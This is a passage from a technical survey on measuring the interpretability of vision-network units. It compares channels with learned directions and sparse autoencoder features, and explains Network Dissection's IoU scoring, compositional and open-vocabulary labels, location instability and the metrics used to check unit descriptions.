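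Their examples also suggest that the older claim seemed right because a few striking images can make almost any direction look meaningful. The top images for one random combination of channels consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset that combination matched heads less well than a single channel did.

The nonlinearity plausibly explains the channels' advantage. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the network can do different things with the channel axes than with other directions. Klindt and colleagues say that researchers had given this explanation informally, and they offer a more formal argument for it.

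Channels are not necessarily the best basis. Zhou and colleagues compared them with random directions, which are a weak baseline because each one mixes all 256 channels. Well-chosen directions could still do better than the channels, as channel 1 minus channel 2 does in the example above.

### Combinations fitted to labelled concepts

One way to choose directions well is to start from the concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, took images in which people had marked hundreds of concepts and learned a set of channel weights for each concept. To predict which parts of an image show concept $c$, they computed

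$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

at every position. $A_k$ is the activation map of channel $k$, and $T_k$ is a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. The bracket is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, and positions above 0.5 count as showing the concept. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives the single-channel version. A second test asked only whether the concept appeared somewhere in the image, and used each channel's average activation instead.

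On images held out from training, the learned combinations beat the best single channel on average in both tasks. In AlexNet's conv5, they did at least as well for 76% of concepts when marking regions and for 88% when detecting presence. The combinations did worse at detecting presence for 133 concepts there, 103 of which had 20 or fewer positive training examples, so their weights probably overfitted.

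The number of channels needed depended on the concept and the task. Performance at marking the regions where a concept appeared peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present took about 15 channels for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts shared channels. For example, one conv5 channel did well on sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responded to the torso of a grazing animal. A shared channel isn't necessarily polysemantic, because the concepts may have something in common that the dataset doesn't label.

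The choice of units can also distort comparisons between networks. Combining channels improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images, but five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels. Fong and Vedaldi infer that self-supervised networks spread these concepts over more channels. If so, testing only single channels will underestimate how much those networks represent.

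Net2Vec is good evidence that a layer contains more information about a concept than its best channel does, but weaker evidence about how the network organises that information. The concept labels determine the channel weights, and a method that can use all 256 channels has an advantage over one limited to a single channel.

### What people recognise more easily

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared channels with combinations of channels by testing people. They used two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 80 channels from each. For every channel, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the whole layer's activations on them. They then applied matrix factorization to the table of activations $A$, allowing no negative numbers:

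$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer, and $Z$ records how strongly each direction is present in each input. The factorization produced ten directions, and the researchers kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. This paired each channel with a direction that captured the most common pattern among the channel's top images.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. In the first experiment, people could sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for instance, they could reject a new image of a monkey without knowing what the unit responded to. The later experiments reduced this problem by matching the categories of the two groups.

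| Experiment | Channels, % correct | Learned directions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Accuracy for the learned directions rose with depth in both networks, but the trend for channels was too weak to be reliable, so the choice of basis seems to matter most in late layers. The learned directions also affected the class scores at least as much as the channels did, according to a gradient-based estimate, so the network was using the patterns that people found easier to recognise.

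The last two rows show how the basis can change a comparison. VGG16 and ResNet50 are about equally interpretable when judged by channels, but ResNet50 is more interpretable when judged by learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, because ResNet50's learned directions were spread over more channels than VGG16's.

This is the most direct evidence for a convolutional classifier, but the 85.1% doesn't estimate how interpretable ResNet50's layers are in the new basis. The researchers chose each direction to fit the most frequent pattern among a channel's top images, which almost guarantees a coherent set of pictures, and they did not factorize the whole layer and test a random sample of the resulting directions. They also report that matching the categories only partly solved the problem of guessing by elimination.

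Klindt and colleagues searched the whole of an early, 256-channel layer in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They used k-means clustering to group similar activation patterns and treated each group's centre as a direction. To score a unit, they used another network to measure the similarity between the five images that activated the unit most. The cluster directions scored higher than both the channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder. The measure may favour clustering, since a method that groups similar activation patterns will tend to find similar images.

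### Training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are now the most popular way to find new directions. They need no concept labels and can produce many more features than the layer has channels. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) describes the common Top-k version.

The researcher runs a large set of images through the trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations as vectors $x$ of length $d$. In a convolutional layer, a natural choice for $x$ is the column of channel values at one position. An encoder then turns each vector into a longer list of $m$ activations:

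$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The next step keeps the $k$ largest values in $a$ and sets the others to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from those few numbers:

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, averaged over the data. After training, each of the $m$ features has a direction in the layer, given by one column of $W_d$. The hope is that a network forced to describe every activation pattern with a few features will learn features that each mean one thing. The objective does not require this, because it measures only reconstruction error and not whether the features match human concepts.

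Some features may never be among the $k$ largest. These dead features contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the main objective doesn't train them. Top-k training therefore usually adds a term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on three vision transformers. In the standard version, between 0 and 200 features were dead, depending on the transformer, the images and $k$.

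A sparse autoencoder's settings can greatly change how interpretable its features appear. In a comparison using the same ImageNet-trained transformer and the same images, the features' average Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, was 0.346 with $k = 32$ and 0.155 with $k = 128$. Adding a penalty on activations outside the top 32 raised the $k = 32$ score to 0.474, with almost the same reconstruction quality. Because the score depends partly on the autoencoder, an evaluator should report the autoencoder's size, $k$ and reconstruction error alongside the result.

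### Do learned features beat the original units?

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether sparse autoencoder features are more interpretable than the units they replace. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference on the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), an automatic estimate of how often people would pass a forced-choice test like the one above.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw units of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, with sparse autoencoder features on photographs of birds, and two measures gave opposite results. In the final layer, the raw units had the higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against 0.050), but the autoencoder features had the higher Autointerpretability Score (0.35 against 0.28), which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations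 from a written description of it. The same split appeared in the three earlier layers tested, though in the earliest the raw units and autoencoder features were nearly tied on both measures.

The averages make the comparison in the earlier layers look more reliable than it is. Chiaburu and colleagues selected up to 200 units for each test and excluded those whose real and predicted activations were all zero. In the earliest layer, this removed 181 of the raw units, so their average Autointerpretability Score is based on only about 19 units.

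Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the Monosemanticity Score hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, or even from random activations. A difference of 0.01 in this score is therefore weak evidence for either basis.

Their own test used concepts people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They trained autoencoders on the whole-image outputs of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, and looked for features that were active when a concept was present. They also edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Groups of up to three features matched the concepts better than single features, which suggests that autoencoders often split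 one concept across several features.

All the autoencoders performed much worse than linear probes, which are classifiers trained with labels to read a concept from the raw activations. Much of the transformer's information about the concepts was not available as individual features. This comparison doesn't show whether autoencoder features are better than single raw units, because a linear probe combines all the units, and Klotz and colleagues did not test raw units one at a time.

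Larger autoencoders weren't reliably better. For the Top-k version on birds, the match with labels improved as the autoencoder grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited photographs peaked at a much smaller size and then worsened sharply. Features in the larger autoencoders evidently tracked things that often appear with a concept in photographs, rather than the concept itself.

Untrained autoencoders also matched more concepts as they grew, because each added feature is another opportunity to match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues subtracted this baseline. A comparison of 256 channels with 8,192 learned features needs a similar correction, or at least an equal number of units from each.

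For a convolutional classifier, the case for combining channels is much stronger than the case for using sparse autoencoders to do it. The human experiments used matrix factorization, and simple clustering did better than a sparse autoencoder in the one direct comparison on a convolutional layer described here. It makes sense to test the channels first, since they need no further training, then test one learned basis on the same images and report both results.

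### Drawing the sample

Few evaluators can show people every unit in a layer, so most have to choose a subset. A random sample lets them estimate the share of interpretable units in the whole layer. If people can interpret 60 of 80 channels drawn at random from a layer of 512, the estimate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the evaluator picked the 80 because their pictures looked interesting, the result can't be used to estimate how many of the other 432 are interpretable.

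To judge a layer, the sample of units also has to come from that layer. Colin and colleagues tested 80 ResNet50 units spread over 43 layers, fewer than two per layer on average. That is enough to compare two bases across a network, but far too few to judge any one layer.

With a fixed number of trials, testing more units is better than testing the same units repeatedly. If $n$ units each get $r$ trials, the variance of the average score is

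$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n r}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between units and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between trials on the same unit. The second term depends only on the total number of trials, while the first shrinks as the number of units grows. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time on average, and the success rates of individual units have a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten trials on each of 80 units give a standard error of about 2.1 points, and one trial on each of 800 units gives about 1.4. The drawback is that a single trial reveals almost nothing about any particular unit.

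Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reached the same conclusion from a pilot study, then tested between 500 and 1,300 sparse autoencoder features in each of six vision transformers. For each of 559 images, they chose the three features that contributed most to the prediction, after excluding features active on more than 10% of image patches. This is a sensible choice, but it means their averages describe features that matter for predictions rather than typical features.

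Evaluators should report how many units in each sample are dead or constant. A dead unit is zero for every image in the dataset, and a constant unit has the same value for all of them. Neither has meaningful top-activating images, because all the images tie and the software will show whichever come first. Leaving these units out without saying so makes the layer look more interpretable. If 40 of a layer's 512 channels are dead and 300 of the others are interpretable, the interpretable channels make up 64% of the live channels but 59% of the layer. Evaluators should give both figures and name the dataset, since a channel that stays at zero on photographs of birds may respond strongly to cars.

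## Matching units to labelled concepts

After choosing the units, an evaluator first tests whether they match concepts that people have marked in photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this test for every channel in a layer against more than a thousand concepts. Most later methods for labelling units build on this procedure or try to correct its flaws.

### The Broden images

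Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", by merging five existing image datasets. In most images, people had outlined objects, parts or materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and software gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The researchers merged synonyms and ignored words for position, so a black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They kept only concepts with at least ten images.

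Zhou and colleagues, who describe the method in more detail, give the total as 1,197 concepts, but their counts for the separate categories add up to 1,376, and they don't explain the difference. Objects (584) and scenes (468) make up most of the list, followed by 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and the 11 colours. A colour appears in 59,250 images on average and a scene in only 38, so a score for a scene such as "bullring" rests on far less evidence than a score for a colour such as "brown".

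### From activation map to label

The method runs every Broden image through the network and collects the activation maps of each unit $k$. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

With 7 × 7 maps, for example, 1,000 images give 49,000 activations, and the threshold is the value that 245 of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold because typical activations differ between units.

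A 7 × 7 map is too coarse to compare with labels for individual pixels, so the method enlarges it to the size of the labelled image. It places each cell's value at the centre of that cell's receptive field and fills in the values between by bilinear interpolation. The unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, is the set of all pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

The next step is to treat this mask as an attempt to outline a concept, and to score the attempt against the region $L_c(x)$ that people marked for each concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

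$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$, such as any texture label if $c$ is a texture. Suppose a unit's masks contain 10,000 pixels in total, people have marked 12,000 pixels as "wheel", and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 = 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.10.

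Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. When several concepts pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score. The wheel unit passes easily, even though 80% of its mask lies outside the wheels. Much worse matches also pass. If two regions have the same area $A$ and share an area $I$, the condition is

$$\frac{I}{2A - I} > 0.04 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I > 0.077\,A$$

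so an overlap of less than 8% is enough.

The pass mark is still well above chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the pass mark, although picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes a chance match more likely. A pass is therefore fair evidence that a unit's strongest activations are related to the concept, but poor evidence that they are limited to it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the mark alters the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. The stable ranking supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular channel is labelled correctly.

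The size of a concept also limits its score, because IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and sky covers 20%, the IoU is at most 0.025, so the unit could fail to qualify as a sky detector even if every pixel in its mask shows sky.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by counting its unique detectors. A layer with ten dog detectors and one wheel detector has eleven detectors but only two unique ones. This is the count that fell by 80% when they rotated AlexNet's conv5. Zhou and colleagues prefer it to the ratio of unique detectors to units in the layer because it better reflects the variety of concepts, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 from 256 channels to 768, the count rose considerably while classification accuracy stayed about the same.

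### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. As a baseline, they used descriptions from an earlier study, in which three people wrote a short phrase for the image patches that most activated each unit. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters judged its best phrase valid.

For these interpretable units, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were automatic labels and others were written by people, but the raters didn't know which.

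| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written labels judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are much better in the last layer than in the first, but worse than the human labels in every layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to the Broden dataset, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units in that layer.

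The 71% in the last row is the share of conv5 units with a good automatic label, leaving out the 62 units for which people had no valid description. If none of those 62 has a good label, the figure for the whole layer is about 54%.

In Zhou and colleagues' results for conv5, raters accepted the automatic label for 75% of object units but only 39% of texture units. They accepted the human label for 90% of the object units and 96% of the texture units. The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for scenes (86% against 81%), though there were only 21 scene units. In some disagreements, the human and automatic labels described different aspects of the same pattern. People labelled one conv4 unit "windows" and the algorithm labelled it "chequered", and for another unit people wrote "horizontal lines" where the automatic label was "crosswalk".

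The raters saw only top-activating patches, so their votes don't show whether the labels also fit weaker activations.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that the dataset may have no label for what a unit detects. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which can't be labelled correctly because Broden doesn't include that concept. A unit may also be more specific than any available label. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, it will overlap with only a small part of the area marked "chair" and may not count as a detector. In both cases the low score reflects the dataset's limited labels, and the unit may still be interpretable.

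Enlarging the map introduces a smaller error, because a unit's response may not be centred in its receptive field, and its mask can then miss the object by a few pixels. The method also tests units one at a time, so it can't find a concept that a group of units represents jointly.

The 0.5% threshold matters more. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet's conv5. They found fewer objects with a stricter threshold, while looser ones gave more units generic labels such as colours and textures. Two units responded to paintings and to horses at the strict setting, but "brown" was the best label for both at a loose one. This shift is at least partly due to the limit that size places on IoU, since larger masks can score well on larger concepts. But the units also responded to brown, which the label "horse" alone omits.

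Finally, each unit gets only one label. Any single word would misdescribe much of what activates the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula. For instance, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers all pixels marked as water or river except the blue ones. These pixels form a mask, so the IoU is calculated the same way as for a single label.

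Mu and Andreas use a beam search because there are too many formulas to test every one. The search starts from the ten single concepts with the highest IoU. It then extends each of them with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen maximum length.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, which has 512 channels, the search raised the average IoU from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. One channel had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised this to 0.17. The channel evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single label in the dataset.

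Part of the increase in IoU is automatic. A search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one, so the best available score can't fall. Adding a concept with OR also takes surprisingly little. Suppose the new concept covers $b$ pixels, none of them in the current formula, and $i$ of these lie in the unit's mask. The IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{i}{b - i} > \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{current}}$$

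At an IoU of 0.10, a new concept can enter the formula if 9.1% of its area lies in the mask. This is far more than expected by chance for a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels, so the association is probably real. But the unit can be below its threshold on nine tenths of the concept's area.

A person therefore has to read the formula and decide whether it makes sense. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen channels and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful channels, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as different kinds of tower, and 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, as in the water example.

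The formulas for the remaining 28 seemed meaningless until someone checked the images. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A polysemantic unit and a unit whose concept has no label can therefore get the same kind of formula, and telling them apart requires looking at the images.

### Labels for weaker activations

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold, so their formulas describe only a unit's strongest responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to all non-zero activations. They used k-means clustering to split a unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they made a mask of the pixels whose activation falls inside it, then searched for the best formula of up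 to three concepts.

The original algorithm took about an hour per search, which was too long to run five searches for each unit. La Rosa and colleagues added a quick estimate of the highest IoU each formula could reach, based on the size and position of the marked regions, and skipped formulas that couldn't have the highest IoU. The average number of formulas they had to score in full fell from 39,656 to 129, and the time per unit fell to less than two minutes.

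Their results for a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places are a good lesson in how to read IoU:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with only a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations have by far the highest IoU and the least informative labels. Most of these labels are unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran their algorithm on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every activation range. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations are unrelated to any concept.

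Scores here can easily be high by chance because the masks are large. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of the pixels have an expected IoU of one third, which is higher than the 0.27 in the table. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without the mask sizes or an untrained network's score for comparison.

Defaults occur where activations are close to zero, which isn't always the weakest range. In a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, defaults were most common in the middle range, where they appeared for 95% of units.

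In the stronger activation ranges, units often show what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization, where moderate activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky and the strongest match particular objects. One unit responded to streets throughout, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a single label based on its strongest activations would have been misleading.

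They inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. Their rule is also strict, because it counts a unit as polysemantic if even one of its five labels is unrelated to the others. The increase probably reflects both real variety and the larger number of labels.

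The weaker ranges deserve attention only if the network uses them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that predictions changed by similar amounts for the wider ranges and the narrow top range. An evaluator who labels only the top 0.5% of activations is therefore likely to miss others that affect the output.

### Words from outside the dataset

Formulas can only combine concepts that are labelled in the dataset. Several methods avoid this limit by taking their vocabulary from models trained on both images and text.

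MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a free-form description of each unit. They trained it on people's descriptions of the image regions that most activate various units. For a new unit, it searches for a phrase that is likely given the unit's top regions but unlikely in general, which discourages descriptions vague enough to suit any unit. Its descriptions agreed well with people's across several types of network.

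CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels units without needing human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP to score how well each word on a long list fits each image in a dataset, then gives each unit the word whose scores across the images most closely follow the unit's activations. It labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes.

CLIP-Dissect is fast, but it compares words with whole images, so it can't easily distinguish a unit that responds to boats from one that responds to the water around them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, point out that methods based on correlation with a concept's presence don't measure whether activations coincide with the concept's position. They regard such methods as complementary to IoU.

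Their own method still compares regions but replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, which divides an image into labelled regions. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits it best. The model, CAT-Seg, can handle concepts it never saw in training. The rest follows the procedure of La Rosa and colleagues, with five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts.

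For a ResNet-18 trained on places, La Rosa and Gilpin compared regions marked automatically by a separate model with human annotations of the same images. In the strongest range, where labels matter most, the average IoU was 0.079 with the automatic regions and 0.070 with the human ones, so automatic annotation didn't lower the scores. However, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels in that range.

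Many of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A similar IoU evidently doesn't guarantee a similar label, so anyone relying on a particular label should look at the images it is based on.

The method is more useful where no annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species, using a concept list that included species, colours and body parts. The alternative, running the network on annotated Broden-style images of everyday scenes, gave units labels such as "pool table", with a high IoU of 0.328, even though the network was trained only on birds. A label can therefore be worse than none, despite a high score, if the images used to assign it don't suit the network.

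They also asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the new method scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, compared with 1.51 for labels from the everyday scenes and 2.59 for labels from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. The fixed-vocabulary labels scored higher for whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32). La Rosa and Gilpin explain that these labels included "bird", which fits a photograph of any bird but doesn't identify the species.

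Users can revise the concept list after seeing the results. One channel in the places network seemed to respond to shop windows, but the closest available label was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. Adding "shop" and "shop window" to the list produced a better label and a higher score. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that adding concepts is safe because the search discards any suggestion that fits worse than the existing ones. But someone who keeps adding words will eventually find one that fits slightly better by chance, so it would be sensible to test a revised label on images not used to choose it.

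### Recognising a part that has no name

Location instability is a measure that can be used even for units that respond consistently to something with no convenient name, such as the area where an animal's neck meets its body. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, trace it to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues on representing a network's part detectors as a graph. The idea is that if a unit always detects the same part, its peak response should be at a steady distance from other landmarks on the body. For a shoulder detector, for example, the distance from the peak to the head shouldn't vary much between animals.

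On each image $I$, the evaluator finds the cell with the unit's highest activation and takes the centre of its receptive field, $\hat{p}$. The distance to a landmark $p_k$, such as the head, is then divided by the diagonal of an image of width $w$ and height $h$:

$$d_I(p_k, \hat{p}) = \frac{\lVert p_k - \hat{p} \rVert}{\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}}$$

The instability of unit $f$ for that landmark is the standard deviation of this distance across images:

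$$D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\mathrm{var}_I\big[d_I(p_k, \hat{p})\big]}$$

Averaging $D_{f,k}$ over all landmarks and units gives the layer's score, and lower is better. Suppose one unit peaks 57, 60 and 63 pixels from the head in three 224 × 224 pixel images. Its instability is about 0.008. If another unit peaks 20, 60 and 100 pixels from the head, its average distance is the same but its instability is about 0.10.

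Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the measure to test a way of training clearer part detectors. They added a term to the training objective to reward each filter for responding to one category of object, at one place in the image. They also suppressed activations far from each filter's peak. They measured instability on photographs of 30 kinds of animal, using the 100 images with the strongest responses for each filter and landmark. Average instability fell from 0.146 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.144 to 0.085 in VGG-16.

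The modified networks also had an extra layer, which accounts for some of the improvement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, added an ordinary layer to the standard networks for a fairer comparison. This alone reduced the instability to 0.136 in AlexNet and 0.121 in VGG-16.

On a second set of animal photographs, they removed the new training term but kept the step that suppresses distant activations. The location instability of VGG-16's top layer hardly changed, at 0.094 without the term and 0.096 with it, even though the term raised the share of activation concentrated around the peak from 37% to 57%. Location instability doesn't measure this concentration because it uses only the position of the strongest cell, so a unit that peaks on the head but also responds to the legs can get an excellent score.

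The same papers report a version of IoU for parts that is calculated separately for each image containing the part. The score is the share of those images in which the IoU exceeds 0.2. The modified training raised VGG-16's score from 0.495 to 0.770. Zhang and Zhu describe Network Dissection as also working image by image, with a threshold of 0.04, but Bau and colleagues' original formula adds up the intersection and union areas over the whole dataset before dividing.

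The distinction matters when a unit responds to images that don't contain the concept. For example, a unit's mask might exactly cover a 1,000-pixel beak in one image and 9,000 pixels of background in another image with no beak. The image-by-image version gives the unit a score of 1.0 because it leaves out the second image. The dataset-wide IoU is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues criticise both IoU and location instability. IoU assumes that a unit's region should match a named part, although nothing in training encourages this, and a unit may well respond to the head and neck together. IoU also depends on the size of the receptive field, which existing methods can only approximate. Location instability avoids both problems but assumes that the distances between parts are fairly constant. It would fail on a snake, whose head and tail move closer together and further apart as it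 bends. They conclude that measuring a filter's interpretability "is still an open problem".

Location instability does not require a name for the part that a unit detects, but people still have to mark the landmarks. Units that detect no part may also score well. The test photographs were cropped around the animal, so a unit that always peaked at the centre of the image could be at a fairly steady distance from the head. Comparing each unit's score with that of a fixed point at the centre would reveal such cases.

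## Checking a description against all of a unit's activations

Most labelling methods choose a label from a unit's strongest activations, so an evaluator still has to check whether the label fits the rest. One way is to use the label to predict the unit's activations across the whole dataset. For example, if a channel detects wheels, it should activate on photographs with wheels and not on those without.

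Researchers have scored such predictions in many ways. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed that the evaluations in 19 studies all compare two lists of numbers. They call their framework NeuronEval and used it to find out which comparisons are reliable.

### Two lists over the same images

The list $a_k$ holds the activation of unit $k$ on every image, with each activation map reduced to one number. The list $c_t$ records whether concept $t$ is present in each image. Its entries can be zeros and ones from an annotated dataset, the share of human raters who saw the concept, or probabilities from a model such as SigLIP. Like CLIP, SigLIP scores how well a text fits an image.

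Several metrics need yes-or-no entries. The evaluator then sets the strongest activations (the top 5%, say) to 1 and the others to 0, and rounds the concept values. Call the resulting lists $a$ and $c$. If $|a|$ images activate the unit, $|c|$ images show the concept and $a \cdot c$ images do both, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a \cdot c}{|a|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot c}{|c|}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{a \cdot c}{|a| + |c| - a \cdot c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,(a \cdot c)}{|a| + |c|}$$

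NeuronEval uses the label to predict the activations, so it treats the activations as the truth, and recall is the share of activating images that show the concept. Some papers instead treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the names "recall" and "precision". The swap changes neither IoU nor F1, and these two scores always rank labels in the same order.

Pearson correlation needs no cut-off for the activations. With $\mu$ for the mean of a list, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $n$ for the number of images, it is

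$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_{k,i} - \mu_a)(c_{t,i} - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

The table describes the main metrics and applies them to the imaginary wheel channel from earlier, which is active for 180 of 200 photographs with a wheel and 196 of 9,800 without one. For simplicity, its activation is always 0 or 1.

| Metric | What it measures | Wheel channel |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating images that show the concept | 0.48 |
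| Precision | Share of concept images that activate the unit | 0.90 |
| IoU | Images with both, divided by images with either | 0.45 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.63 |
| Correlation | How closely the two lists rise and fall together | 0.65 |
| Cosine similarity | As correlation, but without subtracting the means | 0.66 |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall, as the cut-off for concept values varies | 0.45 |
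| AUC | Chance that a random activating image has a higher concept value than a random inactive one (ties count half) | 0.74 |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a random concept image activates the unit more than a random other image (ties count half) | 0.94 |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | Average activation on concept images minus the average on all others | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | Share of images on which the two lists agree | 0.98 |

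The same label for the same channel scores anywhere from 0.45 to 0.98, depending on the metric. Accuracy is almost perfect despite the low recall because 9,604 of the 10,000 images have neither a wheel nor an activation.

### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the problem with six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active only for the first three, so $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. For the label "animal", every entry of $c$ is 1. All three activating images show an animal, so recall is 3/3, but only three of the six animals activate the unit, so precision is 3/6. For "dog", $c = (1,0,1,0,0,0)$, so recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/2.

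| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that activates on pets, the description "pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision. Of the three metrics, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other descriptions.

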